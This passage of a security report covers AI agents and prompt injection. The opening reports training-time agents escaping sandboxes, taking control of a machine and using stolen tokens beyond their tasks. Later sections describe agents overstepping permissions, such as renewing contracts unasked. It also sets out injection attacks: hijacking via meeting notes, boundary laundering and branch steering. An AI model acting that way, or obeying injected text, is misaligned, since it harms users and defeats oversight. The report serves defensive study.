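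With a reduction that large, a company that uses a finished product should expect far fewer such attempts than OpenAI saw in July, but it may still see some if it runs many agents. If 300 of 1,000 unprotected runs attacked the infrastructure, a hundredfold drop would leave about three. At Hugging Face, one agent found 14 tokens, which was enough to supply the others.

The behavior also began outside cyber tests. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access, so it tried, unsuccessfully, to make Artifactory fetch outside material. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface didn't allow. It found that its browser had excessive privileges and used them to take control of the machine and change the time.

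No one told either agent to hack anything. Both were still in training and lacked the safeguards of a finished product, so these cases can't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. But broken links and missing permissions are common in office work, and a filter for hacking requests wouldn't block a spreadsheet task at the start.

The Kimi K3 test weakens the objection further because the model was already widely available when Frontier tested it. But it was still a cyber test, and the model only looked up an answer.

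The safeguards that OpenAI switched off affect how likely an agent is to attack a package proxy, but not what the proxy will do once an attack succeeds. A company that gives its agents the same kind of proxy and a shared login has the same path out of its sandboxes, and an outsider who takes over one of its agents could use it.

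## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived agent can do

In an ordinary agent, the model that reads a hostile document also chooses the next action, so whoever wrote the document may be able to direct any of the agent's tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a design called CaMeL. It assumes that an agent will read hostile text and that the text will sometimes mislead a model, and it aims to limit what the agent can then do.

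### Separating planning from reading

The idea behind CaMeL began with *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which splits the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from anyone else. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and documents, but has no tools.

CaMeL keeps both models and adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software. Before the agent has read anything, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program, calling the tools as needed and using the quarantined model to extract information from text. The quarantined model must return its output in a set format, such as an email address. The interpreter stores that value in a variable and never passes it to the privileged model.

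The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their tags.

The tags also carry over when a model summarizes a file. The interpreter runs the step that produces the summary, so it can give the summary the original file's tags, however the model words it.

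### Sending Bob a document

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the DeepMind team's main example. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The plan has five steps: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document and email it.

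Suppose several people can edit the notes, and one of them has added an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads this instruction, and it can't send anything. The plan has no step that opens the inbox, and the notes can't add one. Untrusted text can't make the agent take an action that isn't already in the plan, a property called control-flow integrity. This holds even if the instruction fools the quarantined model.

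The attacker could instead write a false address for Bob. The quarantined model would return it in the correct format, and the plan would run as written and email the document to a stranger. The DeepMind team identified this weakness in the Dual LLM pattern and designed the tags and policies to address it.

The interpreter treats the address as untrusted because it came from the notes. Under a simple policy, it would send email only to addresses the user already trusts and ask the user about any others. Under a more precise policy, it would check whether the recipient may read the document. It would then block the stranger's address or ask the user about it, but send the email to Bob's real address without asking if he has access. If Bob requested a copy because he doesn't have access, the policy would also hold up the legitimate email.

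The attacker could also leave the address alone and change which document the notes name. If the notes name the salary review instead of the sales proposal, and Bob is allowed to read both, the policy permits the email and Bob gets the wrong document. CaMeL can enforce rules about who receives data, but it can't determine whether the data is correct.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted in a hostile prompt. Given such a prompt, CaMeL's privileged model would presumably include the requested theft in its plan, and only a policy, such as one against sending credentials outside the company, could then stop it.

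### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. Its attacks hide instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reprints CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o, already a fairly old model in 2025. With CaMeL, the agent solved 53.6% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded. In the paper's own tests without a defense, GPT-4o solved 83.0% of the tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded.

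The 29-percentage-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much CaMeL lowers performance, because different teams produced the figures and Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results. CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge.

The DeepMind evaluation did include two attacks that the benchmark counted as successful, presumably with other models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains both. In one, the user told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The DeepMind team considers this kind of attack outside CaMeL's scope because the user told the agent to follow the file, but the user would still lose the money. In the other, the agent only quoted some hotel reviews, and the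 benchmark wrongly counted this as obeying the attacker.

Newer tests confirm CaMeL's security but often find a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (June 2026) connected the released version of CaMeL to AgentDojo through an adapter and reported that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The adapter may have caused some of the failures.

Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and measured the effect of the policies separately. CaMeL completed the task in 32 of 48 runs without policies (67%) and 18 of 48 with them (38%). It blocked every attack in the runs that finished with policies on, but only 1 of 240 attacks succeeded with them off. The policies therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and prevented very few attacks on this benchmark. In about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the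 attack needed an action that the plan for the task would never include, so separating planning from reading was enough to stop it.

The one successful attack was on a task where the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model therefore wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named, which let the file's author choose the agent's actions without changing the program.

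Recent models also resist the benchmark's older attacks without a defense. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) reports that no attack succeeded on a selection of AgentDojo's original cases, with or without a defense. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defense. With CaMeL, only 2.5% succeeded, but the agent completed just 27.5% of its tasks. With a simpler filter, in which a language model finds and removes suspicious instructions, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test of about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than the filter.

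On these numbers, most companies would choose the filter. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also built a filter that stopped every AgentDojo attack while GPT-4o still solved 74% of the tasks, but they concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. An attacker who can keep rewriting a message may eventually find one that the filter misses. Rewriting the message doesn't help the attacker add a step to CaMeL's plan. Willison similarly argues that a defense that catches 99% of attacks fails in application security, because attackers look for the other 1%.

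### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's protection depends on the interpreter tagging every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. For example, a program might label a bank customer as rich, then change the label if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, and CaMeL doesn't tag the label as secret even though it reveals that the balance is high. The program can then use the label to decide whether to email an outsider. The researchers also found that an untrusted value could count as trusted after being inserted into a longer piece of text.

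These are errors in one implementation, and better software could correct them. Garby and colleagues built their own language for agents, with computer-checked proofs of how it tracks data. With GPT-5.2, their agent solved 75% of the banking tasks while enforcing its policies, twice CaMeL's rate. This was partly because the planner could declare in advance which untrusted values to treat as trusted, such as an account number in a bill. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of the 1,296 runs that were attacked, both times with a version of the payment file attack.

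CaMeL can also fail when agents give each other instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on three connected agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the information to an outsider. The first two agents treated this instruction as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planner therefore read the hidden instruction and added an email to its plan.

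Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their fix sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. They tested five models against 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that it might not resist attackers who adapt.

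### Tasks that don't fit a fixed plan

CaMeL's privileged model has to anticipate each possibility before the work starts, whereas an ordinary agent can change course after reading a result. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this requirement caused most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks. Some plans also kept running with the wrong data, for example when a second agent couldn't find the requested dates and returned nearby ones.

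CaMeL reduced the share of tasks solved much more for some models than for others. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues about maintaining industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 solved 87.5% of tasks without CaMeL and 82.1% with it, while Claude Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 fell from 86.6% to 73.2%, and the older GPT-4.1 from 78.4% to 38.1%. They conclude that stronger models generally cope better, but the trend isn't dependable, since Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1 in the maintenance test. They also ran CaMeL without policies, and in Garby's tests policies substantially reduced the share of tasks solved.

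Fixed plans are especially awkward for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and other common events without seeing the screen. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

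An attacker can also target each branch of the plan. If the plan includes closing cookie banners, an advertisement that looks like one can trick the agent into clicking on it and opening a hostile website. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". A policy can't easily prevent it, because the same click action might close a banner or confirm a payment.

Shell commands, which coding agents use constantly, have the same problem. *INFUSE* (October 2026) reported that a control modeled on CaMeL did not measurably reduce attacks on agents that run shell commands. The finding applies only to that adaptation, but it makes sense that it is hard to write a policy for a tool that can read, delete and send files. A coding agent also often has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next.

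The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* openly accepts this restriction and aims to constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). CaMeL probably suits invoices and routine correspondence much better than debugging.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can restrict its agents without rebuilding them around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent can have: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these within one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes, such as deleting a database.

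Meta gives an example for each pair. A travel assistant reads the web and holds the customer's private details, so it asks before it books anything. A research assistant browses freely but has no access to private data. A coding agent can change production systems, but it reads only material from approved authors.

The agent that sends Bob his document has all three properties, because it reads notes that others can edit, opens private files and sends email. Meta's rule would require the user to approve the email or the company to limit recipients to a trusted list. Suppose the agent sends 40 documents a day, 36 of them to people who already have access. If the user had to approve every email, they would make 40 decisions a day. A trusted list would remove those decisions, but a deceived agent could send any of the user's files to anyone on the list. With a CaMeL policy that checks who may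 read each document, the user would have to approve only the four emails to people without access.

CaMeL can make this distinction because it tracks data, whereas the Rule of Two is based only on what the agent can do. But Meta's rule is far easier to apply because it needs no special interpreter or tags. Within its limits, the agent can also change course as it works. It can even switch pairs during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then opening internal systems, provided it can no longer communicate.

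If the restrictions hold, an injected instruction can't make an agent access private data and send it to an outside recipient. But an agent with no access to sensitive data or systems can still act against outsiders, as some did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, although Meta suggests that an injection has no meaningful impact on such an agent. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges and doesn't replace least privilege.

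### Writing the policies and answering the questions

Somebody has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, which the DeepMind team lists among the system's main limitations. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions.

Some sensible rules also don't fit CaMeL's format. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to require a later action. It may also catch problems late. If the agent needs approval to disconnect a computer but its plan doesn't include asking for it, the agent may complete a long investigation before the interpreter blocks the last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou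 and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs and has the model repair any problems.

When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, CaMeL asks the user. Meta and the DeepMind team acknowledge that this can lead to approval fatigue. Precise policies reduce the number of questions but take more work to write. The remaining questions can also be hard to answer. For example, a user who sees an unfamiliar address for Bob may reasonably assume it is his private one.

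### Use in products

In May 2026, Ross McKerchar of Sophos found in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. The harnesses he checked included Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. He advised companies not to wait for such designs and to use controls outside the model to limit the damage a deceived agent can do.

That same month, Microsoft released something similar called FIDES, an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes how FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, then checks the labels before a tool runs. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and passes it to a quarantined model. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planner choose one action at a time instead of requiring a complete plan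 at the start.

Developers have to turn the feature on and label their own data sources. If they forget to label a tool, the framework treats its output as trusted and public, which is the least safe default, though Microsoft is considering a stricter one. Once untrusted text reaches the main model, everything the agent does afterwards also counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

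Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, written about a year after the GitHub MCP demonstration, describes experimental support for information-flow control in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Users have to enable the feature, and it covers only selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server. It would have stopped the demonstrated leak, because it bars an agent that has read both untrusted and private content from posting publicly. But the server, like GitHub's Agentic Workflows, treats everything in private repositories as trusted.

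The labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't authorized to see those figures. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply that draws on both emails may go only to people allowed to read both. Alex is the only one, so the agent can't send that reply to Marco without approval. If the agent has read both emails, this rule may also require approval for a harmless reply to Marco about something else.

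Extending such labels to other services takes considerable work. Microsoft published a gateway that adds them to existing MCP servers, but someone has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from its arguments to its results, and write or choose a policy for it. A company with eight servers and ten tools on each would have to do this for 80 tools. MCP's existing tool annotations can replace some of this work if they are accurate.

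As of July 2026, the most advanced safeguard of this kind was the default check on private-to-public flows in Agentic Workflows. It covers only those flows, and the same model still does both the planning and the reading.

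## Guidance that assumes an agent will be compromised

Few companies can rebuild their agents around an interpreter like CaMeL's. Most buy an agent, connect it to their systems and have to limit it with accounts, tokens, approvals and logs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security, explains how to do this for an agent that may be mistaken or manipulated. Its starting point is that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but doesn't determine what the agent may do there.

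OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in persuading security teams that agents can be deployed safely. Cyber agencies from five countries published their own, more cautious guidance in May.

### Three measures for one invoice agent

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the company's controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another, independent decision.

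OpenAI's main example is an agent that processes approved invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would hold up its work, so it tries to renew the subscription. Even if the vendor and amount are permitted, OpenAI considers the renewal outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences. An employee would recognize a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent, even when nobody has attacked it, may infer that renewing helps it finish the job.

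Suppose the agent can pay any approved vendor up to $5,000 at a time, read purchase orders and email vendors. Its reachable surface is the payment system, the purchase orders and the email account. Its effective blast radius includes mistaken payments, leaked prices and unwanted contracts. The maximum completed effect could reach $200,000 if the agent made 40 payments of $5,000 before anyone looked. A daily limit of $20,000 would reduce that, but it would not stop an unwanted contract renewal, which might cost $1,200 now and commit the company to $3,600 over three years. The company needs a separate approval for new commitments to prevent that.

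OpenAI gives no units or formula for any of this, so two teams could rate the same agent differently. The measures are more useful for finding risks that a control doesn't address. OpenAI also describes an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent can't send one alone, but it has already read the customer's records. It might disclose them by another permitted path, so the company also has to limit what the agent reads.

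### From a manager's request to a payment

The payment system can keep an agent to its task only if it has a record of that task. OpenAI describes a chain of credentials that carries this information from the person who makes the request to the system that acts on it.

The agent first needs its own identity, or the payment system can't tell it apart from the manager. OpenAI would build this identity from several parts, including a list of the agent's software components and identifiers for the running program, the task and the session.

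When the manager asks the agent to pay this week's approved invoices, the company's identity service issues a task token tied to the manager and the running agent. The token can also specify the permitted purpose and scope. The harness then exchanges it for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one kind of action, such as submitting payments. If the harness requests a credential for the contracts system instead, the identity service can compare the request with the task and refuse it before the agent contacts that system.

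The payment system runs its own check when it receives the credential. OpenAI wants each request to carry proof, which another system can verify, of who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits. An audit record then links the manager, the running agent, the task, the action and its result. An ordinary OAuth connection, in which a user approves a scope once and the program keeps using it, has no natural place to record the task.

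Purpose is the hard part to check, because a payment system can match an invoice number against a purchase order but can't judge whether a payment serves the manager's intention. Someone has to translate the request into terms the system can test, such as a list of 37 invoice numbers with their approved amounts. The renewal isn't on the list, so the system rejects the payment. But if the agent can add invoices to the list, it can approve the renewal itself. OpenAI leaves this translation to the reader, which may well be most of the work.

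A deceived agent can also do harm while doing its assigned task. If a fraudster alters the bank account number on a genuine vendor's invoice, the agent's credential still permits the payment. To prevent the loss, the payment system would have to take the account number from the company's vendor records, which the agent must not be able to edit.

Companies may also struggle to buy every part of the chain. OpenAI cites a proposed method for authenticating and authorizing agents, but notes that it is an individual draft, not an internet standard. When a provider runs the agent, OpenAI says the provider is responsible for protecting any credentials it stores and for keeping customers separate, while the customer remains responsible for the access it grants.

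### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Suppose the agent receives a one-hour payment credential at 10:00, and security staff shut the agent down at 10:12 after noticing strange payments. The credential works for another 48 minutes. Anyone with a copy can keep using it, including a second agent to which the first had delegated work.

If the staff instead revoke the agent's payment credential at 10:12 and leave it running, the agent can't submit new payments. But a batch it submitted at 10:11 may still go through, and the agent can still use its email credential to send the vendor list to a stranger. OpenAI therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, and wants responders to be able to do both.

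Revocation isn't always immediate either, since some services accept a revoked credential until it expires. Shorter lifetimes help, because a five-minute credential issued at 10:10 would have expired at 10:15. But over an eight-hour job, the agent would need 96 credentials instead of eight, and a brief failure of the issuing service would interrupt its work.

OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest affected authority so that other work can continue. This is sensible if the responders know how far the breach has spread. In the Salesloft case they didn't, and the first revocation left out the stolen email tokens. Until responders know the extent of a breach, it seems safer to revoke too much access and restore the connections one at a time.

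Restarting the agent requires a separate decision. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists shutting down unwanted activity and verifying containment before resuming as two practices. When OpenAI resumed its July tests with a rebuilt package proxy, an agent soon reached the internet through the proxy, which is a good argument for verifying containment first.

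The three US agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They define a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. An incident in which an agent obeyed a hostile email falls outside that definition, but the company has just as much reason to check its containment before restarting.

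Responders need records to decide what to revoke. OpenAI's minimum includes the person who started the task, the agent, the tool and destination, any approvals, and the result. An access gateway can log what the agent attempted, the computer's security software can log the state of the machine, and the harness can often supply the reason. Together, these records let responders distinguish blocked attempts from completed ones. OpenAI advises against keeping every prompt and document in full, because the log would then become another store of private data. The privacy risk is greater if the company uses an agent to read the logs, since that agent could leak them.

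### Controls close to the effect

OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. An agent can often reach the same effect by several routes. It might pay a vendor through a programming interface, through the payment system's website or by asking another agent. If a company had three agents with three routes each and relied on checks in the harness, it would need nine checks, plus three more for every agent it added. A single limit in the payment system applies to all of these routes. It also applies to someone who uses a stolen token without going through an agent.

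In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. OpenAI calls instructions to the model a weak defense here and relies on repository rules that block unsafe changes. The agent may propose a fix but can't merge it. It can still waste time or propose a harmful change, but that change doesn't reach production.

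Those rules protect production but not the developer's laptop, where the agent could still install the package or write a settings file that the editor runs. The company therefore also needs limits on the environment where the agent works, as OpenAI recommends.

A control close to the effect also has less information. The payment system has the vendor and the amount, but no record that the agent read a suspicious email a minute earlier. The harness has that record, so it can ask for approval when the payment system would not. OpenAI wants checks in both places, along with network limits and monitoring.

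It distinguishes enforced controls from advisory ones, such as a second model that reviews an action and recommends escalation. It argues that an advisory check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode supports this view, because it lets some overeager actions through.

With rented software, the company can only use the limits that the vendor provides. If the vendor's payment product has no daily limit, the next best place to set one is a gateway in front of the product, and the company has to make sure that no agent can bypass the gateway.

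### New tools and new combinations

OpenAI calls each tool integration "a capability grant, not a convenience", and Anthropic came to describe its allowlist entries in much the same way. OpenAI recommends an inventory that records each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. A gateway can then block any tool that isn't listed, even if an agent has found it.

A connector can gain new tools after the company has approved it, so OpenAI advises blocking newly exposed actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. A gateway could do much of this automatically by comparing the current list of tools with the approved one. The comparison would miss a change to a remote server's code if the operator left the tool descriptions the same.

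OpenAI also wants companies to test tools in combination and treat those tests as security tests in their own right. One of its examples is a command shell with unrestricted network access, which lets an agent bypass the limits on its other tools.

Twenty tools make 190 pairs and 80 tools make 3,160, not counting longer chains. No company will test them all by hand. Sorting the tools into five groups by what they do (read private data, read outside text, send data out, change records, or run code) leaves only ten pairs of different groups to consider. The result depends on sorting the tools correctly, and a tool that both reads and sends data belongs in two groups.

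When an action needs a person's approval, OpenAI wants the request to show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. These details would probably alert the person to an email sending 312 customer records to an outside address, which would look routine if the request mentioned only the company's email service.

### What MCP requires

MCP provides some of the links in this chain but doesn't require servers to use them. Authorization remains optional under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July release, as it was in the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025). Local servers that the harness starts as subprocesses should not use the scheme. They instead take credentials from their environment (settings on the user's machine), where long-lived keys are common. OpenAI advises against giving agents such keys.

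For servers that do support authorization, the strictest rules limit where a token can be used. A client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must refuse tokens issued for others. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server needs a separate token to call another service. If attackers steal a token from a company's ticketing server, the company's payment server should therefore refuse it.

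| Matter | Rule in the July 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Supporting authorization | Optional |
| Naming the intended server when requesting a token | Required of clients |
| Rejecting tokens issued for other servers | Required of servers |
| Passing a client's token to another service | Forbidden |
| Requesting only the necessary scopes | Recommended |
| Issuing short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
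| Central control by the company's identity provider | Optional extension |

All the rules in the table except the first and last apply only where a server supports authorization. The Agentic AI Foundation describes further changes in July. One requires clients to check which authorization server a login reply came from when the reply names one, which makes it harder for a malicious authorization server to get a code or token that belongs to a legitimate one.

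The procedure for obtaining extra permissions is less reassuring, because it lets them accumulate in one token. Suppose the invoice agent begins with permission to read invoices. When it tries to submit a payment, the server rejects the request because the agent's token doesn't cover payments. The client should then request a new token that covers both reading invoices and submitting payments. If the agent later has to correct a vendor's address, the next token also covers editing vendor records. A deceived agent with that token could change a vendor's bank account details and then send a payment to the new account.

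Model Context Protocol (MCP) combines the permissions so that an agent keeps the access it still needs and the user doesn't have to authorize it repeatedly. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to a standing expansion of access. A company can reconcile the two by starting each new task with a small scope and a new token, but MCP doesn't require this. The scopes also describe kinds of operation, such as writing files, rather than tasks. A token that complies with every MCP rule can therefore still let the invoice agent renew a subscription.

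Many existing servers fall far short of even the optional rules. Besides the remote servers that had no authentication, Zhou and colleagues found 2,312 (29%) that relied on static tokens or API keys. Together the two groups made up nearly 70% of the servers, and neither group supported the short-lived credentials that OpenAI recommends. The survey appeared in May, before the new release, which deprecates automatic client registration but keeps it for older systems. The researchers had found flaws in that feature at almost every server they tested.

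*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a July audit of 414 MCP servers that anyone could contact over the internet, which found authentication deficiencies in 380 of them (92%). The servers aren't a random sample, and some of the deficiencies are probably less serious than a missing login. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one run, 193 had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were tests or experiments. These figures are less worrying for a company that runs its own servers behind a login than for one whose employees connect to whatever servers they find online.

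### The six agencies' advice

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, sorts the risks of AI agents into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. Design and configuration risks include a system that checks a permission only at startup and still relies on that result after an attacker has taken over a component. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, for example by disabling security updates to keep a system running without restarts. Structural risks come from connections between agents, which can spread one agent's error to the rest. Accountability risks arise when, for example, several agents contribute to a payment and nobody can work out which of them caused a mistake.

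To illustrate privilege risks, the agencies describe an attack on an agent similar to OpenAI's invoice agent. A company lets the agent handle procurement and, to avoid friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews that access after the launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Separate credentials for each task would have limited the attacker more than better logs would.

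The agencies and OpenAI agree on most of the controls, including least privilege, separate identities, isolation and human approval, but the agencies are stricter in places. For high-impact actions, they want credentials issued only when they are needed. They also want agents to prove their identity cryptographically before every privileged call. They say the system's designers or operators should decide when a person must approve an action. Agents should have no permission to write to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. In one scenario, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

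The agencies and OpenAI differ most on which work to give an agent. The agencies write that organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This advice seems to rule out OpenAI's main example, an agent that pays vendors, because that work is hardly low-risk. OpenAI hopes that good controls will let agents take on more ambitious work. The agencies also suggest considering whether the company needs an agent at all, since eliminating a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

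The agencies don't apply this rule consistently. In their conclusion, they advise companies to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow, and they recommend that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, also left the rule out of its May 1 summary announcing the guidance. The restriction seems to be temporary, since the agencies say companies should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

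For the invoice agent, this could mean holding every payment for 24 hours so that somebody can cancel it. Vendors would get their money a day later, and the company might miss some discounts for early payment. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the payments before they go out.

Some harms can't be reversed. Once an agent has sent customer records to a stranger, deleting the agent's copy doesn't get them back. OpenAI warns that disclosure can't always be undone, even though reading changes nothing in the system. An agent that only reads may therefore be more dangerous than one that edits a database with good backups. The best protection is to limit what the agent can read. For example, an agent that has to summarize 12 cases can be given only those cases instead of a search tool that covers all 50,000.

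The British agency returned to the subject in August, calling for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Cost and friction

Following all this advice would be expensive. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list more than 100 recommended practices and don't rank them by cost or benefit. OpenAI's checklist of first actions has seven items, but the first is to list every agent with its owner, purpose, access and possible actions. That is a large job in a company where employees install their own tools. Neither guide includes a cost estimate. A small company would probably do best to start with controls it already has, such as payment limits, separate accounts and the removal of unused connectors.

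Strict controls can also make people less safe. OpenAI acknowledges that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users toward "less governed alternatives". An employee who can't get the approved agent to open a spreadsheet may upload it to a personal account on another service, where the company can't limit or log its use. OpenAI suggests telling people which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

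MCP's maintainers encountered the same problem with logins. Normally, every employee has to authorize every server, which the maintainers say slows adoption and "pushes people toward brittle workarounds". A company with 500 employees and eight servers would need 4,000 authorizations. In June they declared stable an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets an administrator approve each server once, so the same company would need only eight approvals. The employee logs in through the company's identity provider, and the client exchanges a grant from that provider for an access token to each server, without showing another consent screen.

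Model Context Protocol lists Okta as the first supported identity provider, and Anthropic, Visual Studio Code and Asana among the early adopters. The extension also stops employees from accidentally connecting a personal account to a work tool. This would partly fix the weakness that let a Vercel employee use a work account to grant a supplier broad access, provided the company also blocks connections made outside the extension.

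This convenience can give an agent access to more servers than it needs. Every server the administrator enables for a group connects automatically for everyone in it, so a person who needs three of the eight servers may have an agent connected to all eight. The permissions also depend on the employee's groups and roles, not the task. The company gains central control and a single audit trail, but it still has to narrow the agent's access for each job.

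### Evidence for the controls

Neither OpenAI nor the six agencies report measured results for their recommendations. The agencies write that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The server surveys measure how many companies and developers follow good practice, but not how much harm it prevents.

The evidence for single controls is better. Salesforce refused a stolen token because Okta had restricted the addresses that could use it, and AgentBound blocked nine of 14 attacks. It is hard to infer from such results how a full set of controls would perform. Two controls that each stop nine of 14 attacks could together stop all 14, or only the same nine. Controls can also weaken one another. If a company adds an approval step to each of five systems, its employees may stop reading the prompts.

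Part of the case for these controls doesn't depend on trials. If a payment system enforces its rules correctly, an agent can't create a contract with a credential that doesn't allow it, however badly an attacker has deceived the agent. It is less certain that companies will define the tasks well, keep the permissions narrow for years and notice when a tool changes.

A trial could measure this by giving the same agent the same work and the same attacks under different controls. It would have to count the harmful effects that occurred, the ordinary tasks that failed and the approvals people had to give. OpenAI already asks companies to test their agents with malicious instructions hidden in documents. It also wants them to rehearse their response to a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before they allow broad autonomy. Companies that follow this advice will have some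 of the missing figures and could publish them.
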